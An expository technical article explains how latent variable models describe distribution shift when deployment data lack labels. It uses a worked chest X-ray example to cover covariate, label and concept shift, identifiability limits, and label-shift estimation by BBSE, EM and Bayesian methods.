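# Latent variable models for describing distribution shift without test labels

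## The task and the terms

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data it later receives in use. A latent variable model is a statistical model that explains observed data in terms of unobserved quantities, such as the patient's true state of health behind an X-ray image. An analyst can use one to look for a few hidden quantities whose changes would explain the shift, instead of listing every way in which a million new images differ from a million old ones. This approach is most useful when nobody has labelled the new data, because the analyst then cannot count the machine-learning model's mistakes.

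Labels are usually missing when a model is deployed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, list some typical delays: a bank learns of a default months after making the loan, and fraud may be discovered only through an investigation or a late chargeback. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that scans reach the clinic without verified diagnoses, which makes a model's performance there difficult or impossible to assess.

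The task starts with a set of source data (inputs x, each with its correct label y), a trained classifier, which assigns every input to a class, and a deployment batch of unlabeled inputs. The goal is to determine whether the data have changed, how they have changed, and what this means for the classifier's predictions. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) pursue much the same goals in *Failing Loudly*, and write p for the distribution behind the source data and q for the distribution behind the deployment data. So p(x) is the probability of input x in the source data, and q(x) is its probability in deployment. This notation varies across the literature. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) swaps the two letters in its pages on correcting a shift.

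### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to split the joint probability of an input and its label:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The bar means "given", so p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within class y, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a particular input. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under label shift, the class proportions change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, q(x|y) = p(x|y). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a pneumonia model whose developers collected chest X-rays in summer, when the disease is rare, but which doctors use in winter, when it is common.

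Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for an image of a cyclist is still "cyclist".

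Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). Zhang and colleagues give the example of soft drinks, which Americans call by different names in different regions. A translation system that picks the right word in one state can pick the wrong word for the same drink in another.

Terms vary between papers. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and both "prior probability shift" and "target shift" for label shift; medical papers often write "prevalence shift". The kinds of shift also overlap. Label shift normally changes p(y|x) too. For example, if pneumonia is more common in January than in July but looks the same on an X-ray, a faint shadow on a lung is more likely to be pneumonia in January. Zhang and colleagues note that label shift and covariate shift can hold at the same time when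 the input fully determines the label.

Whether to assume label shift or covariate shift depends largely on the causal direction between input and label. Zhang and colleagues regard label shift as reasonable when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift as natural when the input causes the label. Castro and colleagues test the direction by imagining that someone edits the image. A radiologist outlining a tumour would draw a different outline on the edited scan, so in that task the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so in that case the image is an effect of the disease. The test does not always give an answer when the labels come from radiologists' written reports, because the radiologist may have relied on blood results as well as the image.

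The definitions also have a gap, which Chen and Xia (2026) examine in detail in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The source distribution fixes p(y|x) only for inputs that can occur in the source data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then has to classify cartoons. If the source contains no cartoons, the probability under p that a given cartoon is a cat has no definite value, so it makes little sense to claim that q(y|x) equals it. Chen and Xia repair the definition by matching deployment inputs with nearby source inputs and comparing the label distributions of the matched pairs. This gives concept shift a definite size, but the comparison needs labels from both source and deployment data, so it doesn't help someone who has no deployment labels.

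### Latent variables and mixtures

The definitions so far use only x and y. A latent variable model adds a further quantity, z, which nobody observes in the data at hand. It has two parts: a distribution p(z), which gives the probability of each value of z, and a rule p(x|z), which gives the distribution of the inputs that go with that value. One can think of it as a recipe for producing data. Draw a value of z from p(z), draw an input from p(x|z), write down the input and throw away the z. Whoever collects the results has a blend of inputs from all the values of z, which statisticians call a mixture:

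p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x|z).

The sum is over the possible values of z, and it becomes an integral when z is continuous. The probabilities p(z) are the weights of the mixture, and the distributions p(x|z) are its components.

Suppose a classifier flags patients as possibly ill from a chest X-ray. On the source data, its developers measured a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80 of every 100 ill patients) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90 of every 100 healthy patients unflagged). One in ten source patients is ill, so among 1,000 source patients the classifier flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, a total of 170, or 17%.

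This example is a small mixture. Let z be the patient's true state, ill or healthy, and let x be the presence or absence of a flag. Then p(flag) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Whether a variable is latent can depend on the data set. Here z is an ordinary label in the source data, which include each patient's true state, but it is latent in the deployment batch because the true states are missing.

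The hospital now uses the classifier on a deployment batch, and it flags 31% of the patients. Nobody has independently established which of these patients are ill, and there are no other observations.

In a mixture model, a shift is a change in p(z), p(x|z), or both. Castro and colleagues use this idea to classify shifts in medical imaging. Their latent variable is the patient's real anatomy, which the scan measures imperfectly. Moving to patients of other ages, sexes or diets changes p(z), while moving to another scanner or imaging protocol changes p(x|z), because the same anatomy now produces a different image. The two changes often occur together. In one of their examples, a research team builds a brain-tumour model on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, and hospitals then use it on patients with a different spread of ages, scanned on weaker machines.

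Castro and colleagues also include the label, which lets them separate cases that the definitions based only on x and y do not distinguish. A disease may become more common, which changes p(y), or it may start to appear differently in the body, which changes p(z|y). The people who write the labels may also adopt another grading scale, which changes p(y|x) even though the patients and images have not changed.

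When only p(z) changes, the description of a shift can be very short: with two classes, it is a single number, however many pixels the images have. A change in p(x|z) can take as many forms as there are ways to alter an image, so the analyst has to restrict it before the model is useful. Mixtures entered the study of distribution shift early. In 2006, Storkey and Sugiyama's *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* criticized the literature for still lacking a "Bayesian generative perspective", meaning an explicit model of how the training and test data are generated.

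### Posterior probability and identifiability

Given an input, it is natural to ask which value of z lies behind it. The answer is the posterior probability, which Bayes' rule supplies:

p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x).

Of the 170 flagged patients in the source data, 80 are ill, so the posterior probability of illness given a flag is 80/170, or about 47%, up from 10% before the X-ray. For an unflagged patient it is 20/830, or about 2.4%. The posterior depends on both p(z) and p(x|z), so one that is right for the source data may be wrong for a deployment batch in which either has changed.

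A posterior is calculated by assuming a model, whereas identifiability concerns whether the data can determine that model. Suppose someone takes coins from a large bag, tosses each once, and gets heads half the time. The bag may hold only fair coins, or it may hold two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. Both bags give the same distribution of results, so the contents of the bag are not identifiable, however many coins are tossed.

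Observing more about each coin can change that. If each coin is tossed twice, the trick coins always give the same face twice, while fair coins do so only half the time. An assumption can also help. If the experimenter knows that the bag holds only trick coins, the share of heads is the share of two-headed coins, and single tosses are enough. A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Sampling error is a separate problem, which shrinks as the data grow.

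*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) states that it is impossible to estimate how well a model performs on a new, unlabelled batch without making some assumption about the shift.

The assumptions differ mainly in what z is. It may be the class itself, as in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (2022), where several unlabelled collections differ in their class proportions but share the same p(x|y). It may be a subgroup that nobody recorded. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this shift as a change from Σ α_i p_i(x, y) to Σ β_i p_i(x, y), where the weights change from α to β but the components p_i stay the same. It may be a continuous factor such as camera angle. In *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, Piratla (2023) cites an experiment in which changing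 the angle was enough to move a sofa detector's average precision between 0.1 and 1. Or z may be a state that drifts from batch to batch, such as the level of infection behind waves of positive COVID-19 tests, an example from University of Pennsylvania lecture notes.

### Detecting, describing and judging a shift

Detecting a shift can be easy. If the X-ray batch holds 1,000 patients, one standard error around the source figure of 17% is about 1.2 percentage points, so 31% is almost twelve standard errors away, too far for chance to be a serious explanation. For richer data, a two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Neither calculation shows what has changed.

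Leest and colleagues show why this matters, using a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will fail to renew. If recorded listening activity falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them are about to leave. Or the data pipeline may have failed to match some users with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their habits and their risk of leaving have not changed. The recorded activity can look the same in both cases.

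They then simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, without using the new labels. One method was importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift and weights the source examples so that their inputs resemble the new ones. When listening had really declined, its average error was 0.01, against 0.12 for assuming that the score had not changed. When the pipeline had failed, its error was 0.16, against 0.09 for assuming no change, so correcting for the wrong kind of shift was worse than making no correction. These are simulated faults in a single illustrative case, but the mechanism is fairly general. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) shows mathematically that correcting for covariate shift or label shift when a hidden subgroup has actually grown leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

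The choice of remedy also depends on the description of the shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues observe that a light adjustment of a model's output probabilities can often correct for a change in prevalence, but may make those probabilities much worse if the images changed instead (*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, 2024).

Even a correct description of a shift does not establish how the shift affects accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues remark that data shift constantly in practice and that many of the changes are benign. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls a shift "malicious" only if it worsens the model's performance, and covariate, label and concept shift can all be malicious. The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it is malicious. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a failure that wipes out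 a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in updating one other feature may do a lot.

The loss of accuracy under distribution shift also depends on the model. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested three image classifiers with different architectures, all trained on one collection of aerial and satellite pictures, on pictures from other collections. All three lost accuracy, by amounts that varied with the new collection and the architecture.

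## What unlabelled data leave undetermined

The hospital's classifier flagged 17% of the source patients and 31% of the deployment batch. Suppose the flag is the only thing on record about each new patient. Write π for the prevalence (the share of the batch who are ill), s for the sensitivity and c for the specificity. Then

π s + (1 − π)(1 − c) = 0.31.

This is one equation with three unknowns. A larger batch would estimate the 0.31 more precisely, but it would not add a second equation, so the prevalence cannot be determined without an assumption about the other two quantities.

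### Three worlds with the same flag rate

Under covariate shift, the hospital sees more patients with suspicious X-rays, but a flagged patient is still ill with probability 47.1% and an unflagged one with probability 2.4%, as in the source data. The prevalence is therefore 0.31 × 0.471 + 0.69 × 0.024, or 16%. Sensitivity and specificity do change, to about 90% and 80%.

Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity keep their source values, and the equation then gives a prevalence of 30%.

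Alternatively, the hospital may have bought a new scanner whose images make more healthy lungs look diseased. If specificity fell to 74% and nothing else changed, the prevalence is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.26 also comes to about 0.31.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 163 | 146 | 164 | 47% |
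| Label shift | 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| New scanner | 100 | 80 | 230 | 26% |

The last column is what a doctor looking at a flag would want to know, and it varies threefold.

Another possibility is that the winter has brought a lung disease absent from the source data. If the old disease still affects 10% of patients and the classifier flags everyone who has the new one, then about 16% of the batch have the new disease. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) explains that class proportions are then not identifiable without additional assumptions, because the new class's share and what its inputs look like are both unknown. One common remedy is a separability condition, which requires that the new class not overlap the known ones in part of the input space. According to the paper, such conditions are difficult to enforce in practice.

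### What richer inputs can settle

Using more of the information in an X-ray than the classifier's flag removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose the classifier gives each patient a score and flags scores above 1.28. Among healthy source patients the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and among ill ones a bell curve centred on 2.12, both with a standard deviation of 1. (These values reproduce the specificity of 90% and the sensitivity of 80%.) Under label shift, the deployment scores must follow a mixture of the same two curves. If they pile up halfway between the peaks, no mixture will fit, and the analyst can reject label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposes a two-sample test for this purpose.

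Now suppose a blend of 70% healthy and 30% ill fits the scores perfectly. Label shift gives a prevalence of 30%, as before. Covariate shift fits equally well, because it allows any q(x), provided similar inputs occur in the source. It estimates prevalence by averaging the source probability of illness at each score over the batch, which gives about 19%. The scanner explanation also fits if the scanner makes two in nine healthy patients look exactly like ill ones, and the prevalence is then still 10%.

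The score brings covariate shift closer to label shift (19% instead of 16%). A more informative input would bring them closer still, and they would agree if the input determined the diagnosis completely. But the score still cannot rule out a scanner whose effects look like the disease. A real scanner would probably also change the grain or contrast of every image, which would be visible in the full images, but the scores alone cannot establish this.

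*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a learner who knows that some way of summarizing the inputs works for both source and deployment data, but not which one. Sometimes the labelled source data are enough to find it, because the wrong summaries classify the source badly. Sometimes the learner also needs the unlabelled deployment inputs, because a wrong summary puts them far from any source example. Sometimes even both together are not enough. For example, suppose one source class is at the lower left of a square and the other at the upper right, while all the deployment points are at the upper left. Horizontal and vertical position each separate the source classes perfectly, but they assign the deployment points to opposite classes, and no number of unlabelled points can show which assignment is correct.

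A few labels can distinguish these three cases. If the hospital checked whether 40 flagged patients were actually ill, it would expect to find about 19 ill under covariate shift, 31 under label shift and 10 with the new scanner.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state the general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. With unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled deployment data, an analyst would know the source distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of deployment inputs q(x) exactly. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the deployment data is then identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, leave exactly one possible q(y|x).

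The "if" half holds because someone who knows q(x) and q(y|x) knows how often each input occurs and how often each answer to it is wrong, and can add up the errors.

For the "only if" half, suppose that two candidates for q(y|x) remain and disagree about some inputs. We can construct a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever candidate 1 makes illness more likely than candidate 2 does, and "ill" wherever candidate 1 makes it less likely. On these inputs, the classifier makes more mistakes under candidate 1 than under candidate 2. Its accuracy therefore depends on which candidate is true, and the available data cannot determine that.

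No single method of estimating accuracy can therefore be right for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the construction used above, two overlapping bell curves mixed in new proportions. A method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa, because the available data are identical in both cases. Their own method did better than its competitors in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it too must fail on some shifts.

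They claim that the two errors differ for every classifier in this example, which goes slightly too far and rests on a sign error in their derivation. With the scores above, a classifier that never flags anyone has an error of 19% under covariate shift and 30% under label shift, while one that flags everyone has errors of 81% and 70%. The order reverses, so some cut-off in between must give the same error under both. The general result still holds, because it concerns arbitrary classifiers and needs only one whose errors differ. But the example does show that an analyst's particular classifier may have the same error under both shifts.

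Covariate shift and label shift each determine a single q(y|x) under certain conditions. Under covariate shift, the source data must cover the deployment inputs. Under label shift, no class's input distribution may be a mixture of the others'. As *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) points out, the ratio q(x)/p(x) can be estimated directly from the inputs, which are available in both the source and deployment data. The label ratio q(y)/p(y) has to be inferred, because the deployment labels are missing.

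If inputs and labels may both change freely, unlabelled data cannot show how a model's performance has changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the input distribution stays the same but the labels could change in any way. Anyone comparing only the inputs would conclude that performance had not changed. The paper makes an intermediate assumption, called sparse joint shift, that the labels and a few features may shift but the distribution of the remaining features, given the labels and those few features, stays the same.

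Even an assumption that looks restrictive may not be enough to determine the shift from unlabelled data. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) studies a family of shifts in which a formula with adjustable parameters gives the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y). Different parameters can produce exactly the same q(x). In the simplest case, the input is unrelated to the label, such as a flag decided by a coin toss, so the prevalence can change without affecting the flags. The ambiguity can also arise when the inputs are informative about the label. According to the paper, adding a penalty term when fitting such a model can select one solution but cannot supply the missing information. A single estimate from the software is therefore not evidence that the data determine it.

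### Prediction sets for each class

The problem remains even when a user asks for less than an accuracy figure. Some classifiers return a set of plausible labels when a single answer is uncertain, and a user may want these sets to contain the true label for, say, 90% of patients in every class. Always returning every label would meet this target but would not help the doctor, so the sets should also be small. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that source data and unlabelled deployment inputs are not, in general, enough to achieve both.

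Their proof again uses two worlds with the same observable data. According to the classifier's scores, inputs in region B fit a particular class well, and inputs in region A fit it badly. In the first world the class occurs only in B, and in the second it occurs in A too. A rule that uses no deployment labels produces the same prediction sets in both worlds. If it includes the class often enough in A to be reliable in the second world, its sets are needlessly large in the first. The argument also covers rules that make random choices.

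This is a worst-case result for unrestricted shifts. Han and colleagues say plainly that it does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that ties the deployment data to the source. Nor does it mean that source data are useless on a typical shift, and their experiments are mixed on that point. They compared one cut-off for all classes with a separate cut-off for each class, both set on source data and aiming at 90% coverage:

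- For recognizing actions performed by new people, separate cut-offs raised average coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes from 73.5% to 81.0%.
- When they moved from one action data set to another, coverage in the weakest classes was close to zero either way.
- When they moved from sketches to photographs, coverage of the single weakest class rose from 45.6% to 61.7%, but the average for the weakest tenth fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the average set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9.

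Nothing in the source cut-offs alone showed in advance which of these outcomes to expect.

They also calculate how many deployment labels are needed. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 74 labelled examples per class when there are 60 classes. The same formula gives 42 per class for the two classes in the X-ray example. If only 10% of the patients are ill, finding 42 ill patients by random sampling means establishing the correct diagnosis for about 420 patients. These per-class numbers are the minimum for the procedure to give any informative cut-off. The number needed for an accurate cut-off grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

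### Concept shift can be invisible

Concept shift is the hardest case. If a hospital changes only its grading scale, the X-rays stay the same, so a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect the shift.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried this on their own detector, CALD, which monitors TabPFN. TabPFN is a pretrained network that classifies the rows of a table using labelled rows supplied with them, without retraining for each task. CALD briefly retrains the network's last stage to contradict the network's original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled source sample. These two goals conflict less on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so CALD raises an alarm when the loss on the labelled sample is unusually low.

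The researchers created a concept shift in ten data sets by permuting the class labels of the evaluation batches and leaving the inputs unchanged. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random shifted batch as more suspicious than a random unshifted one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten data sets the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 98.2 points and the AUROC was 0.56 both before and after the shift.

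The exception was Covertype, where the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to their sampling. They drew the evaluation batch class by class, so relabelling slightly changed the mix of inputs, and the detector picked up that change rather than the concept shift.

They also simulated label shift. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven data sets, although accuracy barely changed. The detector missed the shift on two others, Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, whose classes have such similar inputs that even a large change in their proportions hardly affects q(x). The result on the tenth, UCI Heart, is hard to interpret because the AUROC was already 0.88 with no shift.

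The experiment is small, with two random seeds, and permuting all the classes is far more drastic than most real changes. A real concept shift may also come with a detectable change in the inputs. But the main finding hardly depends on the sample size, because no detector that uses only inputs can do better than chance if the input distribution stays the same. The absence of an alarm from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model is still accurate.

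### Choosing an assumption from outside knowledge

The missing information has to come from elsewhere, usually from people who know how the data were produced. Castro and colleagues recommend first establishing who the patients were, how the clinic selected them, which machines and protocols it used, and who assigned the labels and how. The next step is to decide whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, using the imaginary editing test described earlier.

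The causal direction between image and label depends on how the label was obtained. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesion photographs. If the label is a biopsy result, the disease causes the image, and the changes to look for are in prevalence or in how the disease appears. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from looking at the lesion, the image causes the label, and the likely changes are in the mix of patients or in the labellers' standards. Label shift can therefore be the appropriate assumption in one project and covariate shift in another, even with the same photographs.

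Sometimes neither the image nor the label causes the other, because something unobserved influences both. Castro and colleagues note that researchers often treat this case as if the label were the cause. But Lipton and colleagues point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift strictly holds here, though label shift may still be a good approximation.

Causal direction alone does not determine which kind of shift has occurred, since a disease that causes the image can become more common in the same month that the scanner is replaced. One also has to consider what could have changed at each stage of the pipeline, especially in how cases were selected. For example, patients get a biopsy only if their lesion already looks suspicious, so a data set of biopsied lesions does not represent lesions in general. Selection by appearance acts like a change in the mix of patients, and selection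 by diagnosis acts like a change in prevalence. Selection by both can create associations between image and label that do not exist in the population. Developers can also cause a label shift by balancing the classes for training and then deploying the model where one class is rare.

In the X-ray example, suppose the true state comes from a laboratory test. The disease then causes the image, which favours label shift. A prevalence of 30% is a reasonable reading if it is now winter and the hospital's records show the same scanner, software and referral rules as before, but not if the scanner changed the week before the flag rate rose. In that case, the hospital could scan 50 people known to be healthy. It would expect about 5 flags at the old specificity and about 13 at the lower one, so this small test could help rule out one of the explanations. A change in referral rules is harder to handle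 because ill patients may now arrive at a different stage of the disease, which would change p(x|y) as well as the prevalence.

Castro and colleagues see no clear solution when the labelling standard has changed, other than adjusting the labels or redoing some of them. When a disease appears differently in the body, they think correcting for the change requires strong assumptions about its form.

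The table sets out the main assumptions available to someone without deployment labels. The third column is the one to defend from outside knowledge.

| Assumption | What is latent in the deployment batch | What stays fixed | Extra data or knowledge needed | What the analyst reads out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The label | p(y\|x) | Source inputs that cover the deployment inputs | Importance weights q(x)/p(x) |
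| Label shift | The class | p(x\|y), with no new classes | Labelled source data in which the classes look different | Class proportions q(y) |
| Sparse joint shift | The class, and which features moved | The remaining features, given the label and the features that moved | Separate, meaningful features and a limit on how many moved | The features that moved and the change in the labels |
| Latent subgroup shift | Membership of an unrecorded subgroup | Everything within a subgroup | A proxy for the subgroup, or several data sets with different mixes | Subgroup proportions |
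| Shift in continuous factors | A few quantities, such as camera angle | p(x\|z), the way the factors produce an input | Source data in which the factors vary, ideally with some measured values | The distribution of each factor in the batch |
| Drifting state | A state that changes from batch to batch | The rules by which the state evolves and produces data | Batches in time order | The current state, with its uncertainty |

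## Estimating changed class proportions

Suppose the hospital has good reason, based on its records, to accept label shift. The latent variable is then each new patient's class, and the task, called quantification, is to estimate the class proportions q(y). The simplest method is to count the patients the classifier flags, which gives 31%. But that count includes healthy patients flagged by mistake and leaves out ill patients the classifier missed.

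### Correcting the count with a confusion matrix

The classifier is a fixed function of the image, so under label shift it still flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. With these values, the flag-rate equation from the previous section becomes

0.31 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π),

which gives π = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* extends this correction to any number of classes under the name black box shift estimation (BBSE). The "black box" is the classifier, since the method uses only its outputs. The analyst runs it on held-out source data and tabulates the predicted classes against the true ones. The result is the confusion matrix, here with each entry as a share of all source patients:

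| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Let w_ill be the ratio of the deployment share of ill patients to the source share, and w_healthy the same ratio for healthy patients. Then each row, reweighted, has to match the new batch:

0.08 w_ill + 0.09 w_healthy = 0.31

0.02 w_ill + 0.81 w_healthy = 0.69

The solution is w_ill = 3 and w_healthy = 0.78. Multiplying these by the source proportions of 10% and 90% gives 30% ill and 70% healthy. With k classes there are k equations, or Cw = μ in matrix form, where μ lists the share of the batch in each predicted class, and the estimate is w = C⁻¹μ. Under label shift these ratios are also the importance weights, so a developer could retrain the classifier counting each ill source patient three times.

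Lipton and colleagues report that a forerunner of this idea appeared in epidemiology in 1966. The quantification literature calls the two-class version "adjusted classify and count".

BBSE works with a biased or inaccurate classifier, as long as the error rates within each class stay the same. Every class in the batch must also occur in the source data, and the matrix C must be invertible. C is not invertible if the flag is unrelated to illness, like the coin toss in the previous section, because every prevalence then gives the same flag rate. With more classes, C is also not invertible if the classifier cannot distinguish two of them at all. The equations then determine the combined share of those two classes but not the share of each.

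A weak classifier causes a milder form of the same problem by making the prevalence estimate less precise. In a batch of 500 patients, the flag rate of 31% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the estimated prevalence, or a 95% margin of about ±6 points. If the classifier flagged 40% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.10 and the margin about ±41 points.

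The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If they come from 1,000 source patients, only 100 of whom were ill, the margin of error for the X-ray classifier grows from ±6 to ±7 points. Even an unlimited deployment batch would leave a margin of about ±4 points, which only more labelled source data would reduce.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound of the same form. The squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

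(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where n is the number of source examples and m the number of deployment examples. The number σ measures how far C is from being non-invertible, and the term ‖w‖² grows with the size of the shift. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest source class. A class with few source examples therefore makes the weights uncertain however good the classifier is.

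### Reweighting, averaging and repeating

A flag is a crude summary of an X-ray, but most classifiers also output a probability for each class. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed how to estimate the class proportions from these probabilities using expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with latent variables. EM alternates between estimating the latent values from the current model and re-estimating the model from those values.

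Under label shift, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class y for a deployment input x proportional to π_y p(x|y), where π_y is the class's share of the batch. Nobody has a good model of p(x|y) for X-ray images, but none is necessary. Bayes' rule in the source data gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y), and the factor p(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels. What remains is

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × π_y / p(y).

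The procedure starts from the source proportions. It reweights every patient's probabilities by this formula, averages them over the batch, takes the averages as the new proportions, and repeats. In the X-ray case the source probabilities of illness are 47.1% for a flagged patient and 2.4% for an unflagged one:

| Round | Prevalence assumed | Ill, if flagged | Ill, if not flagged | Average over the batch |
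|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 68.9% | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 27.5% |
| Limit | 30% | 77.4% | 8.7% | 30% |

The procedure settles at 30% because only there does the average equal the assumed prevalence. It also gives a corrected probability for each patient.

The first round gives the covariate-shift estimate from the previous section. The later rounds are right only if label shift holds.

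EM looks for the proportions that make the observed inputs most probable. That means maximizing

Σ_i log Σ_y π_y p(y|x_i) / p(y),

where i runs over the patients in the batch. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, note that this function is concave, so there is no lower peak on which the search could get stuck.

When only a flag is available for each patient, EM and BBSE both estimate 30%. With the scores from the previous section, which follow two overlapping bell curves, EM is slightly more precise than BBSE. If the curves are known exactly, the margin of error for 500 patients is ±5.3 points with EM and ±5.8 with BBSE, an improvement equivalent to adding about 17% more patients.

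### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

EM treats the classifier's outputs as true source probabilities. Suppose an overconfident classifier outputs 80% for flagged patients and 1% for unflagged ones, when the true figures are 47% and 2.4%. If a batch has no shift and the classifier flags the usual 17% of patients, EM converges to a prevalence of 16% instead of the true 10%. BBSE still gives 10% because it uses the classifier's measured error rates, not its stated probabilities.

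Garg and colleagues prove that EM finds the right proportions, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated on the source data and meets the same invertibility condition as BBSE. This calibration requires that, among all source inputs that receive the same full list of class probabilities, the classes occur in the listed proportions, which is stricter than calibrating each class separately.

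A classifier can be calibrated and still be coarse. The values 47.1% and 2.4% are calibrated because they are the actual frequencies of illness among flagged and unflagged source patients, but they do not distinguish a borderline flag from an obvious one. BBSE uses the same coarse grouping, since the confusion matrix records only the predicted class. Garg and colleagues therefore describe BBSE as roughly equivalent to EM after a coarse calibration.

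The researchers tested this on synthetic data, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, drawing new class proportions at random and resampling the test images to match. EM with finely calibrated probabilities had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than its competitors' throughout, depending on the size of the shift. With only the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix, EM did about as well as BBSE, so its advantage came from the finer probabilities rather than from maximizing a likelihood. The ranking applies to cases where label shift holds exactly, as it did here because the researchers resampled within classes.

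They calibrated the network with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by one number, the temperature, and adds a correction for each class. This method fits the temperature and corrections on held-out source labels. They cite earlier experiments in which EM did worse than BBSE with an ordinary neural network but better after this calibration.

EM's error comes from sampling and miscalibration. A larger batch reduces only the sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. A detailed calibration may overfit if a hospital has few labelled source examples, and BBSE is the safer choice when that happens.

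### A range of plausible proportions

BBSE and EM each return a single estimate. In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) instead compute a posterior distribution over the proportions, which shows how plausible each value is given the data. They treat the source proportions, the deployment proportions and the classifier's error rates as unknown, and give each a prior distribution. The only data they use are counts of how many source examples of each class received each prediction, and how many deployment examples received each prediction. A sampling algorithm then draws combinations of the unknowns that are consistent with both sets of counts.

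In the X-ray case, with 500 deployment patients, 1,000 source patients and flat priors, the 95% interval would be roughly 23% to 37%. This includes the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, which is left out if they are fixed at 80% and 90%.

The approach is most helpful when the confusion matrix is barely invertible. Ziegler and Czyż simulated three classes in which the classifier recognized the first 96% of the time but could hardly tell the second from the third. They used 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled examples, and the true proportions were 60%, 30% and 10%. BBSE returned negative proportions. The posterior was narrow for the first class and wide for the other two, showing that the data determined the sum of those two well but not how it was split between them.

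Ziegler and Czyż also used a classic set of breast-tumour records to build an unlabelled batch of 150, in which 30% of the tumours were malignant. EM estimated 28%, and counting the classifier's predictions gave 34%. Both estimates are reasonable for such a small batch, but they argue that someone ordering drugs based on either figure would do better with an interval.

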